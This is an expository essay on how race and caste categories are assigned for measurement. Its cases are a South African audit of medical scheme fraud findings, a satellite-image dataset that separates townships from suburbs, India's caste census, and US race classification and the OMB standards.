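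The panel's definition of "black" refers to how people identify, but nobody asked the providers how they identified. At least for this audit, the new answer to Posel's question was that a statistician decided each person's race, and his decision had no effect on the person's rights.

### The figures

In his first analysis, Kimmie found that Black providers were almost one and a half times as likely as others to be found guilty. At GEMS the ratio rose from 1.5 in 2013 to 2.5 in 2017. At Discovery it rose from 1.25 in 2014 to 1.61 in 2017, then fell back to its 2014 level in 2018. At Medscheme it was about 4 in both 2016 and 2017. The panel described the Medscheme figure as "400% more likely", but a ratio of 4 means 300% more likely.

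Ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Before 2016 Medscheme found only about 70 providers guilty a year, roughly 0.2% of the total. Kimmie himself considered Medscheme's ratios for those years not very meaningful, even where statistically significant.

The gap was much larger in some professions than in others. The interim report singled out professions in which at least one of the three organisations had a ratio above 4:

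| Profession | Medscheme | GEMS | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapists | 12 | 6 | 1.87 |
| Dieticians | 9.52 | 3.86 | 4.85 |
| Social workers | 7.44 | 4.01 | 6.91 |
| Psychologists | 5.79 | 3.87 | 3.81 |
| Registered counsellors | 3.34 | 1.88 | 5.12 |
| Obstetricians | 2.45 | 4.11 | 1.37 |

Other professions showed no gap. The panel chose these rows for their high values, so they show how large the gap could get, not what was typical. The same caution applies to examples in the final report, such as the ratio of between 6.39 and 6.78 for Black anaesthetists at Medscheme in 2018. Kimmie's last set of tables covers 26 professions over seven or eight years for three organisations, or about 600 combinations, and some would look extreme by chance alone. For radiologists at Discovery in 2014, he estimated a ratio of 2.5 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 9.05, which is consistent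 with no gap or a large gap in either direction. The overall ratios are far steadier because they are based on many more cases.

Kimmie also calculated the probability of gaps of this size if race and guilt were unrelated, which was practically zero for the overall ratio. In its final report, the panel reasoned that a very small probability made it likely that the gap "could be attributed to the provider being black". That goes too far, because the calculation makes chance a poor explanation but does not rule out any others. Kimmie was more careful, and wrote that his results showed a correlation that some other variable might explain.

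### The objections

The schemes argued that they had not caused the gap, because their software did not use race and they had a duty to follow up tip-offs from the public. Medscheme recalculated its ratio using only cases that its software had flagged, and got 2.99. GEMS's experts, using their own corrections, got 1.24 for cases that began with software and 1.3 for cases that began with the hotline. The panel replied that a duty to investigate tip-offs does not explain why Black providers were more likely to be found guilty. This is only partly convincing, because if informants reported Black providers more often, even-handed investigators would still find more of them guilty. But the gap remained in both schemes' software cases, and software can produce a racial gap without using race as an input.

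The hardest dispute was about confounding, in which a factor linked to both race and guilty findings creates a misleading connection between them. Discovery's main candidate was direct payment, because a scheme that pays the provider instead of the patient may give the provider more opportunity to overcharge. Discovery calculated that its ratio fell to 1.09 after accounting for direct payment, the year of the case and whether there had been a tip-off about the provider the year before. Its outside experts split providers by payment method and found ratios of 1.038 and 0.983, so there was almost no gap within either group.

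The two sides first argued over a percentage. Discovery correctly pointed out that most providers on direct payment were white, but most providers overall were white, so the relevant comparison is the share of each group on direct payment. In 2019, that share was 81% of Discovery's Black practitioners (10,423 of 12,833) and 65% of the others (17,297 of 26,611).

Kimmie's more important argument was that direct payment is not a confounder, because by the standard definition a confounder cannot be a consequence of the thing being studied. He reasoned that Black practitioners more often treat patients who cannot pay up front and claim the money back later, so they more often need direct payment. If so, payment method is one of the ways race leads to guilty findings, and holding it constant hides part of the effect, as controlling for schooling does where a state has rationed schooling by race.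 Medscheme accepted that direct payment was not a confounder, and GEMS did not dispute this.

Kimmie's argument is right about how to measure the whole gap, but Discovery's calculation is still useful. If the gap nearly disappears among providers with the same payment method, that is a strong clue about how it arises. The regulator could then ask whether direct payment leads to more overcharging or whether schemes watch directly paid providers more closely. Both would produce the same numbers, but only closer monitoring would be a fault in the detection system.

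GEMS and one of Discovery's experts pointed to social disadvantage as an explanation for the racial disparities. The panel called it illogical to use disadvantage "to explain (or explain away)" them. But poverty among a provider's patients might explain a high ratio without excusing it, and a scheme needs that explanation to know what to change.

Medscheme proposed accounting for several other variables, such as profession and the number of claims a provider submitted. Its ratio was 1.35, 1.02, 1.01 or 0.88, depending on which variables were chosen. The panel noted that the three organisations disagreed about which factors mattered and did not explain how they had chosen them. Profession alone cannot fully explain the disparity at Medscheme, since Kimmie found large gaps among people in the same profession.

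Discovery complained that the panel had taken for granted that the true ratio was 1. The panel answered that Black and non-Black providers have "equivalent propensities" for fraud, waste and abuse, so equal treatment would give equal results. This is a reasonable starting point. Once someone shows discrimination on the ground of race, South African law similarly requires the other side to show that it was fair. But the panel's answer is a presumption that neither side could test, and the panel had no data on how often providers actually overcharged.

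### The 2023 reanalysis

The panel asked Kimmie to redo his work in response to several objections, some of them about arithmetic. GEMS had said that he ignored how often each provider dealt with the scheme. Its experts imagined five Black practitioners with 95 consultations each and five others with 5 each. The Black practitioners would be half of the providers but account for 95% of the consultations, so they would naturally attract more investigations. Discovery said that he had counted a provider investigated in several years several times in the numerator but only once in the denominator. Hospitals and company practices have no surname, so his default had classified them all as "Not Black".

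For the new analysis Kimmie obtained the number of visits or claims for each provider. He also made a second version of the provider list, leaving out almost 6,500 practices whose names included words such as "hospital" or "clinic". To avoid the double counting, he analysed each year separately, with the practice as the unit. He then fitted three statistical models for each organisation and year. One used race alone, as before, another added the raw number of visits, and the last sorted providers into ten bands by number of visits, so that a few very busy practices could not distort the result. These are the ratios for the shorter list:

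| | Race alone | With number of visits | With visits in ten bands | Lowest and highest year, race alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMS | 1.99 | 2.39 | 1.57 | 1.63 (2012), 2.84 (2017) |
| Medscheme | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 2.99 (2018), 7.55 (2015) |
| Discovery | 1.48 | 1.80 | 2.34 | 1.20 (2012), 1.78 (2017) |

Kimmie concluded that the changes did not significantly affect his findings. That is fair for Medscheme, whose ratio hardly moved. GEMS's objection had some merit, since its ratio fell from 1.99 to 1.57 once he compared providers with similar numbers of visits. The higher figure with raw visit numbers is less trustworthy, because Kimmie thought a few extreme cases had probably distorted it. At Discovery, adjusting for visits widened the gap, which suggests that its Black providers had fewer visits than others and were still found guilty more often. The yearly results for Discovery, which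 run from 1.48 to 2.12, are a better guide than its overall figure of 2.34, which is higher than any average of the yearly results from the same model could be.

Dropping the hospitals and companies raised the ratio for GEMS from 1.76 to 1.99, so including them had made the gap look smaller. GEMS replied that nearly 8,000 more such practices remained in the data, but did not give the panel its list. If those practices resembled the ones Kimmie had removed, taking them out would probably have raised the ratio further.

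GEMS and Medscheme accepted the adjustment for visits. Discovery did not, arguing that Kimmie should have used the number of visits as a weight, and it repeated its objections about surnames and direct payment. Applying the standard of probability used in civil courts, the panel decided that the ratios were "on balance correct" and that any valid criticism would lower them only slightly. The evidence supports the panel on the existence of a gap. GEMS's own experts still put its ratio at 1.28 after their corrections. Medscheme's fell to about 1 only under some choices of variables, and its expert never settled on one of them. The size of the gap is less certain than the panel allowed, above all for Discovery, where it depends on whether payment method is held constant.

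### From a finding to a rule

In 2021 the panel had found that all three organisations were responsible for unfair racial discrimination, which is a legal conclusion. Its final report, dated April 2025 and published that July, retreated to a factual finding that the ratios show racial discrimination. The panel said it did so because much had changed since 2019, individual cases needed individual hearings, and a legal finding might lead to years of litigation. It also stressed that it was not calling the schemes racist. It recommended that schemes and the regulator calculate the ratios every year for each profession. The panel also wanted full openness about the algorithms, but Discovery objected that this would help dishonest providers avoid detection. As a fallback, the panel suggested letting only the regulator see how the algorithms work.

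In March 2026 the regulator issued an order, Circular 10. According to Moonstone's *CMS moves to rein in how medical schemes investigate fraud* (2026), it requires schemes to review their algorithms and decisions for discriminatory results, warn providers early and keep clawbacks proportionate. It also bans profiling by race, and a binding code of conduct is to follow. The ban alone would change little in software that never used race. The review could change more, but a scheme cannot compare results by race until someone has assigned a race to each provider, either by asking providers or by inferring it from their surnames.

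The panel never tested the algorithms separately from the tip-offs and the investigators, so if the regulator corrected only the software, the gap might remain. Parliament's health committee has already gone further than this evidence. Parliament of South Africa (2026) reported that the committee believed the inquiry had exposed "racially biased algorithmic systems" and wanted to know how providers would be compensated.

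A company owned by the physiotherapists' professional society asked the High Court in Pretoria to strike down the clawback power in section 59(3), arguing that it made a scheme the judge in its own case. Judge Corrie van der Westhuizen dismissed the application on 17 June 2026. According to Moonstone's *High Court upholds medical schemes' recovery powers* (2026), he held that the section must be read with the rest of the Act and its regulations. If the procedure for disputes is inadequate, the government can amend the regulations. Providers can also appeal to the regulator.

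The court did not decide whether schemes had discriminated by race. According to the lawyers David and Ngubane, the case concerned the constitutional rights to fair administrative action and to have a court decide a dispute, so Kimmie's ratios were not at issue. Nor did the judge approve every way in which schemes use clawbacks. David and Ngubane think a later case could raise the question of whether a scheme is legally competent to find anyone guilty of fraud, and every "guilty" in the audit's data is such a finding. They also doubt that the appeal route could cope if providers used it for every disputed invoice. In April 2026 members of a parliamentary committee had criticised the regulator for relying on twenty-year-old computer systems. Parliament of South Africa (2026) reported that the regulator conceded its outdated platform had contributed to a fall in its target for resolving complaints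 from 85% to 75%.

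## When the state stops recording a category: South African townships and Indian caste

The medical schemes' files did not record race, so a statistician inferred it from surnames. Governments create larger gaps in the data when they stop recording a category they once enforced. Officials may do this in good faith, to stop treating people differently, but the inequality that the category produced remains. Anyone who wants to measure it has to reconstruct the old category and find an accepted basis for its boundaries. South Africa's census grouped the townships that apartheid created with the suburbs it favoured, and ten graduate students separated them again. India stopped counting most castes after 1931 and plans to resume in 2027, while officials, campaigners and judges argue about who may classify the answers.

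### Townships and suburbs under one heading

A township is a neighbourhood that the apartheid state set aside for people it had not classified as white. Under the Group Areas Act of 1950, officials forced Black, Coloured and Indian people out of the cities and onto small plots of uniform size on the outskirts. They spent much less on the townships than on the suburbs. Parliament repealed the law in 1991, but aerial images still show green, thinly built suburbs and densely gridded townships.

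Statistics South Africa, the agency that runs the census, divides the country into enumeration areas of 100 to 250 households and assigns each a land-use type. In 2011 it classed both townships and suburbs as "formal residential". Stats SA's *Appendix E*, which draws on the manual for officers in the 1996 census, describes a formal urban area as an "ordinary town or city area" and contrasts it with the informal areas where squatters live. A township of brick houses and a rich suburb are both formal in that sense.

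Mapmakers have also become wary of the word "township". In 2016, someone on a mailing list asked for the boundaries of townships in Mpumalanga province. Booysen, a cartographer at the University of Pretoria, doubted in *Townships polygons for Mpumalanga* that a map called "townships" still existed and called it "a sensitive issue".

The government uses the census to allocate public spending. MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024) slightly overstates the effect when it says the shared heading therefore hides townships from the people who decide where clinics and schools go, because planners can still find poor areas from the census questions on household income, water and toilets. But nobody can use the official map to find out whether the places apartheid underfunded have caught up with those it favoured.

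### How ten students redrew the boundary

In *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (2021), Raesetje Sefala, Timnit Gebru and colleagues set out to label townships as a separate category again. Sefala, who grew up in a township in Limpopo province, continued the work at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit Gebru founded.

The South African National Space Agency gave the researchers 6,768 satellite images of all nine provinces, taken between 2006 and 2017. The census supplied the land use, but only for 2011, so they labelled only the 550 images from that year, which cover the whole country. (They give the pixel width as both 10 metres and 2.5 metres. Only 2.5 can be right, since at 10 metres the 550 images would cover South Africa about twenty times over.) The third source was a map of every building in the country, 12.5 million of them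 in 2011, which the electricity company Eskom had made with a state research council. Eskom's mappers worked from images, without field visits. Independent checkers found error rates below 1.5% in a sample of urban areas, but a false positive rate of up to 17% in rural ones.

None of these sources identified townships. The researchers listed the 1,655 places that the census classified as formal residential and recruited ten graduate students from the University of the Witwatersrand, two of them from KwaZulu-Natal and one from each of the other provinces. Every student went through the whole list, marked the places they believed were townships and noted whether they were certain. They often asked relatives or township residents to check their answers. The dataset labels a place a township if at least three students marked it as one, or if one student did and Wikipedia or another outside source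 confirmed it. Wikipedia supplied 362 townships, and property websites supplied lists of suburbs.

The researchers thought students were most likely to mistake townships for suburbs, because they had to remember what a place had been in 2011. The voting rule also makes this mistake more likely, since a small township that Wikipedia had missed needed three votes, and usually only one of the ten students came from its province. These are still errors in the ordinary sense, because the apartheid government officially designated townships and left records against which a student's answer could in principle be checked, whereas a race classification could be checked only against another classification.

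### From twelve classes to four

The team then labeled each pixel, starting with twelve classes made up of the census's land uses, with townships now separate, and a background class. They trained a U-Net, a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image, to predict these labels. They used the network's mistakes on 19 images to decide how to improve the labels.

Accuracy is a poor guide to such a model. In the finished dataset 97.6% of pixels are background, meaning land without buildings, so a program that answered "background" every time would be 97.6% accurate. The researchers therefore also reported Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

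κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pixels where the model's output matches the label, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. The program that labels every pixel "background" scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Labels | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Census land use only, 12 classes | 61% | 0.015 |
| Land use and buildings, 12 classes | 92.94% | 0.630 |
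| Land use and buildings, 4 classes | 96.14% | 0.758 |

The first model was almost useless because the census marks the designated use of a whole area, and an empty field zoned for industry looks like any other empty field. Adding the buildings fixed most of this problem. The model still confused types that look alike, such as farmhouses and smallholdings, so the researchers merged the twelve classes into four. "Wealthy" covers suburbs, smallholdings and farms. "Non wealthy" covers townships, informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters such as hostels. The other two classes are nonresidential buildings and background.

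The last rise in kappa needs careful interpretation because each model is scored against its own labels. Merging classes removes distinctions the model was getting wrong, so kappa would rise even if the model had learned nothing new. The merger also makes the labels less useful for the project's original purpose. The team had separated townships from suburbs by hand, but the four-class labels group townships with villages and squatter settlements. Someone with only the final labels can still tell a township from a suburb, which was the main aim, but cannot measure townships separately.

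The class names "wealthy" and "non wealthy" raise a different problem. The researchers chose them partly by looking at property websites, where suburban houses, smallholdings and farms cost far more than houses in townships and villages. Nobody measured the wealth of any neighbourhood. A place is "non wealthy" because students remembered it as a township or the census classified it as a village. Sefala and colleagues acknowledged that some township households are now wealthy, and argued that if a whole township became wealthy, it would start to look like a suburb. That is plausible for a model classifying new images, but the 2011 labels record type of settlement. A farm labourer's cottage would likewise count as wealthy along with the owner's house.

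The labels "wealthy" and "non wealthy" are easier to publish than the racial terms in the Group Areas Act, and they describe roughly what satellite images show. They also make the boundary look economic, although for townships the apartheid state drew it.

### Cost, results and later use

The work took two years. The researchers did not publish its cost, but said they had "highly constrained resources". For comparison, they cited an American dataset of the Chesapeake Bay watershed, which covers about a seventh of the area and took ten months and $1.3 million. Part of the saving came from reusing government files that already contained many of the labels.

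They then trained the U-Net and a second network, DeepLabV3+, on part of the final data. To test whether a model could work in a province outside its training data, they trained on eight provinces and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each province. The U-Net's kappa averaged 0.77, ranging from 0.75 in the Northern Cape to 0.81 in North West, and DeepLabV3+ averaged 0.70. They also reported precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right, of about 90% or more for most classes. The precision figures are harder to interpret because, in the main test, precision rises as the required overlap with the labels gets stricter, when a stricter test should lower it. Results were weakest for nonresidential areas, with only 58% of their pixels classified correctly in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg.

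As a demonstration, the team ran the model on Gauteng images from 2017. They estimated that about 60% of the vacant land developed since 2011 had become wealthy housing and about 30% non-wealthy housing. They had no 2017 labels to check this against, and another of their estimates is a reason for caution, since it has only about 45% of the pixels that were wealthy in 2011 still wealthy in 2017. Neighbourhoods do not change that fast, so much of the apparent change is probably error, some of it from the difference in image resolution, which the researchers noted. A separate study of Gauteng supports the broad trend better, having found that expensive formal housing dominated construction.

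In January 2024 DAIR shared the data with the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy institute that was using it to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment. Sefala told MIT Technology Review that she wanted the work to push the government to label townships itself. DAIR now offers the dataset free, but limits it to non-commercial use and requires a request form, because an insurer or a lender could use the labels to charge township residents more. It also publishes a map on which anyone can report a neighbourhood they think is mislabelled, a modest form of appeal that the census does not offer.

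Newer satellite work does not replace the dataset. *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) maps slums, rather than townships, in twelve cities, including Cape Town. A township of planned brick houses may not be a slum, so the boundary drawn under apartheid again goes unrecorded.

### Colonial censuses and the ranking of castes

India's case is older, and a foreign state did the recording. A caste is a group that people are born into and have traditionally married within. Caste has also often determined people's work, and who would eat with them or take water from their hands. There are thousands of castes, most of them local. Brahmanical texts describe only four ranks: Brahmans (priests), Kshatriyas (warriors), Vaishyas (merchants) and Shudras (labourers). Higher castes treated the people below all four as untouchable.

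British officials asked about caste from the first census of India, in 1871–72, and kept changing how they arranged the answers. In 1891 they grouped castes by traditional occupation. For the 1901 census the commissioner, Herbert Risley, told his staff to rank castes by social precedence as Indian public opinion recognised it, and local committees advised on the order. Risley also believed that caste rank followed race, and had measured people's noses to try to prove it.

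The economic historian Dharma Kumar studied how reliable these counts are. *Counting castes, questioning categories* (Ravikumar, 2026) draws on her work for the point that the line between a caste and a sub-caste is "almost a matter of individual preference". Census reports did not all follow the same principles, so a caste's count could rise or fall between two censuses because a clerk had regrouped it.

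Many Indians understood the census as an official ruling on rank and tried to influence it. Khatris, a largely commercial caste in the north, held a conference in 1901 to protest against being placed with the Vaishyas, and won a place among the Kshatriyas. The government dropped the ranking for the next census, but caste associations kept petitioning for new names and higher places. L. S. S. O'Malley, who ran the 1911 census in Bengal, reported that the petitions he received weighed one and a half maunds, or more than 50 kilograms. J. H. Hutton, the commissioner in 1931, noticed that some castes claiming to be Brahmans had claimed ten years earlier to be Rajputs, a warrior group.

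This was a looping effect in Hacking's sense. Officials published a ranking, people organised to change their place in it, and the organisations lasted longer than the census that had prompted them. Since independence the incentive has largely reversed, because quotas in education and government jobs go to castes with a low official status. Large landowning groups such as the Jats and the Marathas have campaigned to be classed as backward.

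The 1931 census also helped to fix the category at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Hutton's staff decided which castes counted as "depressed" using tests that included whether Brahmans would serve a caste as priests, whether higher castes would take water from its members, and whether it could use public wells and enter temples. In 1936 the colonial government published a list of Scheduled Castes, and independent India adopted a revised one in 1950. The tests somewhat resemble the "general acceptance" test in South Africa's race law, since both depended on how neighbours treated people. But Hutton applied his to whole castes, and the list was meant to give these groups political representation.

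### How far colonial rule made caste

Nicholas Dirks, an American historian and anthropologist, gave the best-known account of the censuses' effect in *Castes of Mind* (2001). He argued that before colonial rule caste was one of many overlapping identities, including sect, village, lineage and service to a king. In the small southern kingdom of Pudukkottai, which he had studied earlier, a group's standing depended heavily on its relation to the king. The British removed the kings' power, took Brahmanical texts as a guide to the whole society, and then counted and ranked everybody accordingly. Dirks concluded that colonial rule produced caste as a single system that covers all of India and explains everything about it, though he did not claim that the British had invented caste itself.

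His critics mostly dispute his account of caste before British rule. In *Caste, Society and Politics in India* (1999), Susan Bayly traced the hardening of caste to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when Indian rulers, warriors and Brahman officials had reasons to insist on rank. Norbert Peabody pointed to an official of the kingdom of Marwar who listed households by caste in the mid-seventeenth century, long before any British census there, and argued that early colonial counts borrowed from Indian practice. Although Kumar doubted the figures, she used caste data in *Land and Caste in South India* (1965) to argue that untouchable castes made up a substantial class of landless labourers before the British could have created one.

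The critics have the stronger argument about origins, since a list that a king's official drew up around 1660 cannot be a colonial product, and neither can the exclusion that Hutton's tests described. Dirks is more convincing about scale, because the Marwar lists served one kingdom and its taxes, while the census put every Hindu in the subcontinent into a named caste and, for a time, published a ranking of the castes. A caste label in a modern dataset reflects both histories. The group and the treatment it received are usually older than the state's record, but the official list of groups, with one entry per person and legal consequences attached, descends from the colonial list.

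The state that recorded caste did less to create it than the apartheid state did to create its race groups. The colonial government used coercion against some of the communities it listed, especially those it declared criminal tribes, but it recorded most Indians only in tables and did not issue them identity cards.

### Eighty years without a count

The Second World War cut short India's 1941 census, and officials published no full caste tables. Independent India's leaders hoped that caste would fade, and from 1951 the census recorded caste and tribe only for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups with reserved seats in the legislatures.

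The gap began to matter when the state extended quotas to a third category, the Other Backward Classes (OBC), which are groups that the government considers socially and educationally disadvantaged but that are not on the other two lists. In 1980, a commission under B. P. Mandal had to estimate their size. It had no newer count, so it projected the 1931 figures forward and estimated that OBCs made up 52% of the population. Based on that report, the government announced a quota of 27% of central government jobs in 1990. A colonial count was therefore still shaping policy about sixty years after the state had stopped counting, and critics of the quota had no way to check the estimate.

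In 2011 the government tried to fill the gap with a separate Socio-Economic and Caste Census. It asked people to name their caste and recorded about 4.6 million different answers, whereas the 1931 census had listed 4,147 castes. People gave sub-castes, clan names and surnames, and enumerators spelled the same name in different ways. The government later told the Supreme Court that the design had been flawed and the data were too inaccurate to use.

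### Census 2027

India's next census will record everyone's caste for the first time since 1931. The Registrar General published its 40 questions on 14 August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Centre notifies 40 questions for Census 2027; caste, SC, ST status included* (2026). The questions cover whether a person belongs to a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe, and what the person's caste is. The caste question is open-ended, so the enumerator writes down whatever name the respondent gives.

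Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, describes OBC as a policy and administrative category that caste has played a large part in shaping. Someone therefore has to match each recorded caste name to a list before OBCs can be counted. Baudh (2026), in *Census 2027 will count caste*, expects OBC groups and the "General" castes, which have no reserved status, to remain unseen, although the caste count was revived to make them visible.

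J. K. Bajaj, who sat on the commission that studied how to subdivide the OBC list, predicted in an interview with Nair (2026), *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, that the same method would produce the same result as in 2011. He gave examples of how counting by name can split one caste or merge unrelated ones. Enumerators may write Balija and Balaja for one caste. Bhandari and Modi each refer to entirely different communities in different regions. Kapu and Telaga may be two names for one caste, but more than one group is called Kapu.

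The decision to merge two caste names can determine the result of an audit. Suppose a college admits 300 of 1,000 applicants who give the caste name P, 20 of 200 who give the name Q, and 30% of everyone else. If P and Q count as separate castes, the risk ratio for Q is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, and an auditor would flag the college. If they count as one caste, its admission rate is 320 out of 1,200, the risk ratio is 0.89, and the college passes the four-fifths rule. The applicants and decisions are the same in both cases.

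Supporters of the open question have suggested that AI can clean up the answers afterwards. Bajaj rejects this, saying that no model can correct this kind of error and that "AI is not a social scientist". That is too pessimistic as a general claim about models. Current language models do well at tasks like matching Balija to Balaja, and the district on the form would help to separate one group of Bhandaris from another. But Bajaj is right about cases like Kapu and Telaga if the people concerned disagree about whether they are one caste. A model would still give an answer, but there would be no correct one to find, and the question would be settled without anyone having to defend the choice.

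Bajaj also objected that census officials have no legal authority to combine entries once enumerators have recorded them. If he is right, even a perfect matching program would produce a table that nobody had the power to adopt. He proposes matching each answer to cleaned-up central and state lists during the interview, when the enumerator can still ask the respondent about it.

Ravikumar opposes restricting people to the existing lists, which leave out some communities. He thinks administrative convenience is a poor reason to force people's identities into predetermined categories, and he adds that the lists of Scheduled Castes and Tribes themselves go back to colonial classification. Both men have a point. Bajaj needs census totals that can support a quota, while Ravikumar wants a record of what people call themselves. An open question could serve both if the government published the raw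 answers and the rules for grouping them, so that critics could regroup the names and see what changed.

The OBC Federation of India asked the Supreme Court to require a drop-down menu of OBC castes in the 2027 census. As The New Indian Express' *SC declines plea for pre-loaded OBC caste menu in Census 2027* (2026) reported on 28 October, the judges called this a policy decision and sent the petition to the Registrar General, who had already chosen an open-ended question.

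In another case, Aakash Goel, an activist from Delhi, wants officials to check caste claims in the census against documents. On 12 October the judges asked the government how it would identify false claims to OBC, Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe status, and said that people with genuine claims must not lose their rights, according to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks caste verification SOP under Census* (2026). The worry is reasonable for group totals, since a group that exaggerates its numbers strengthens its claim to a larger quota. But a false answer doesn't get an individual a job or university place under a quota. That requires a caste certificate from a local official, and the Census Act keeps individual answers confidential and out of court.

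Checking documents would also change what the census measures. Many people have no certificate, either because their caste has no reserved status or because they never applied for one, and a verified count would miss the second group. Certificates can also be disputed. In late November the Supreme Court asked the government to reconsider the OBC certificate rules for children raised by single mothers, and to examine what a change would mean after a divorce or where parents share custody (Hindustan Times' *SC asks Centre to review OBC certificate rules for children* (2026)). Enumerators who had to apply such rules would be deciding each person's caste, much as South Africa's enumerators decided each person's race in 1951. On 26 November the court gave the government one week to submit its census procedure, including how enumerators will record caste and how it will be verified (Daily Kesari's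 *जनगणनेसंदर्भातील ‘एसओपी‘ मागितली* (2026)).

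## United States race categories in fairness research

Researchers who test software for bias usually take their racial groups from the federal government's list of races. American courts and officials spent more than a century deciding people's race, and the list still follows some of the distinctions they drew, although people now mostly identify their own race.

### Who counted as white

From 1790, an immigrant had to be a "free white person" to become an American citizen. Congress added people of African descent in 1870, so other immigrants had to argue that they were white. The legal scholar Ian Haney López counted 52 published court decisions on such claims between 1878 and 1952. Judges relied on skin colour, ethnology textbooks, earlier cases and what they took to be common knowledge, and contradicted one another on whether Syrians and Indians were white.

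Takao Ozawa was born in Japan, studied at the University of California and had lived in the United States for most of his life when the Supreme Court decided his case in 1922. The justices rejected skin colour as a test because complexions vary too much within every race. They held that "white" meant Caucasian and denied him citizenship because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian" (quoted in Benthall and Haynes).

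Three months after the Supreme Court denied Takao Ozawa citizenship on the grounds that "white" meant Caucasian, Bhagat Singh Thind tried to use that definition. He was born in Amritsar, had served in the US Army, and could point to anthropologists who classified northern Indians as Caucasian. The Court accepted that he might be Caucasian but ruled that he was not white, because the word meant whatever ordinary people meant by it. Justice George Sutherland wrote both opinions. The government then stripped dozens of Indians of their citizenship. Congress ended the racial requirement for naturalization in 1952.

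The Thind test resembles the "general acceptance" test that South Africa adopted in 1950, but nobody asked how Thind's own neighbours saw him. The Court ruled on Indians as a whole, and the ruling applied to people who had never been to court.

### One drop

For people born in the country, race affected whom they could marry and which schools and railway carriages they could use. Each state had its own definition of race. Homer Plessy, who had one Black great-grandparent, challenged segregated trains in Louisiana. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1896 and left the states to decide how much African ancestry made someone "colored".

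The federal census also kept changing its race categories. It counted "mulattoes" in 1870 and 1880, and in 1890 it added "quadroons", defined as people of "one-fourth black blood". In 1900 the only category for people of African descent was Negro. Mulatto returned in 1910 and 1920, but the census dropped it permanently in 1930 and adopted the one-drop rule, under which any African ancestor made a person a Negro. The 1930 form also listed "Mexican" as a race. *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States*, by the Census Bureau researchers Jensen and Jones, notes that every census since 1790 has asked about race and no two have asked in quite the same way.

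Virginia wrote a strict version of the one-drop rule into its Racial Integrity Act of 1924. The act defined a white person as someone with "no trace whatsoever" of non-Caucasian blood. It made an exception for people with one-sixteenth or less Native ancestry, because some leading white families claimed descent from Pocahontas. White people could marry only other white people. The act let the state registrar issue certificates of a person's racial composition.

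Walter Plecker, a doctor, was Virginia's registrar of vital statistics from 1912 to 1946. He believed that every Native family in the state had some African ancestry and was therefore colored. He told clerks and midwives not to register babies as Indian, and he added warnings to the backs of birth certificates that already listed people as Indian. In 1943 he sent local officials a list, by county, of the surnames of families he accused of trying to pass as Native or white.

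Some of Plecker's evidence came from nineteenth-century records that described people as "colored". In 1924 a clerk refused Atha Sorrells a licence to marry a white man because of such records, and her side argued that earlier clerks had also used the word for Native people. Judge Henry Holt let her marry, remarking that a person has millions of ancestors over twenty-five generations and that he could not prove all of his own had been white. South African legislators made much the same point about white families in 1950.

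Plecker's changes were label errors in the ordinary sense. His rule depended on African ancestry, a fact about a family tree, and he presumed that ancestry when he should have had to show it. Whether a child had Monacan parents didn't depend on what his office wrote down. The Supreme Court struck down the marriage ban in 1967, but the altered records remained. A tribe applying for federal recognition normally has to document its continuous existence, and Plecker had damaged the documents. Six Virginia tribes won recognition in 2018 through a special Act of Congress.

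### The federal standard

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, federal agencies needed statistics to find out whether employers, schools and landlords were discriminating, and each agency used its own categories. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued a common standard, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which it has since revised twice. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) lists civil rights reporting first among the directive's purposes.

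| Version | Categories | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White), with Hispanic origin recorded as an ethnicity | One category per person; for people of mixed background, the one that best matches their "recognition in his community" |
| 1997 | Five races (Pacific Islanders now separate from Asians), with Hispanic origin still an ethnicity | Preferably the person, who may choose more than one race; an observer where that is more practical |
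| 2024 | Seven categories in a single question, adding Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African | The person, who may choose several |

Some of the lists' boundaries came from the older law. The 1977 standard defined white people as those with origins in Europe, North Africa or the Middle East, which kept Syrians white, as most judges had eventually ruled. It grouped people from the Indian subcontinent with Asians, as the judges in Thind's case might have done, although the 1970 census had counted them as white. It defined a Black person as someone with origins in "any" of the Black racial groups of Africa, so agencies could count a person with one Black great-grandparent as Black, much as Virginia had.

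The purpose was now the opposite of Virginia's. An employer who refuses to hire people because he sees them as Black is applying the old rule, and an agency needs roughly the same groups to catch him. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* calls the categories "socio-political constructs" and bars agencies from using them to decide who is eligible for a federal programme. This differs from South Africa's register, where a person's entry determined their rights.

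People now report their own race on the census, but officials still influence the answers. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million to 33.8 million. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to changes in how it designed the question and coded and processed the answers.

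According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), many Latinos had been choosing "Some other race" because the form did not count Hispanic origin as a race, and the imprecise results made anti-discrimination laws harder to enforce. The 2024 revision addressed this problem, but some researchers worried that a single question on race and ethnicity would make the figures for Afro-Latinos less precise.

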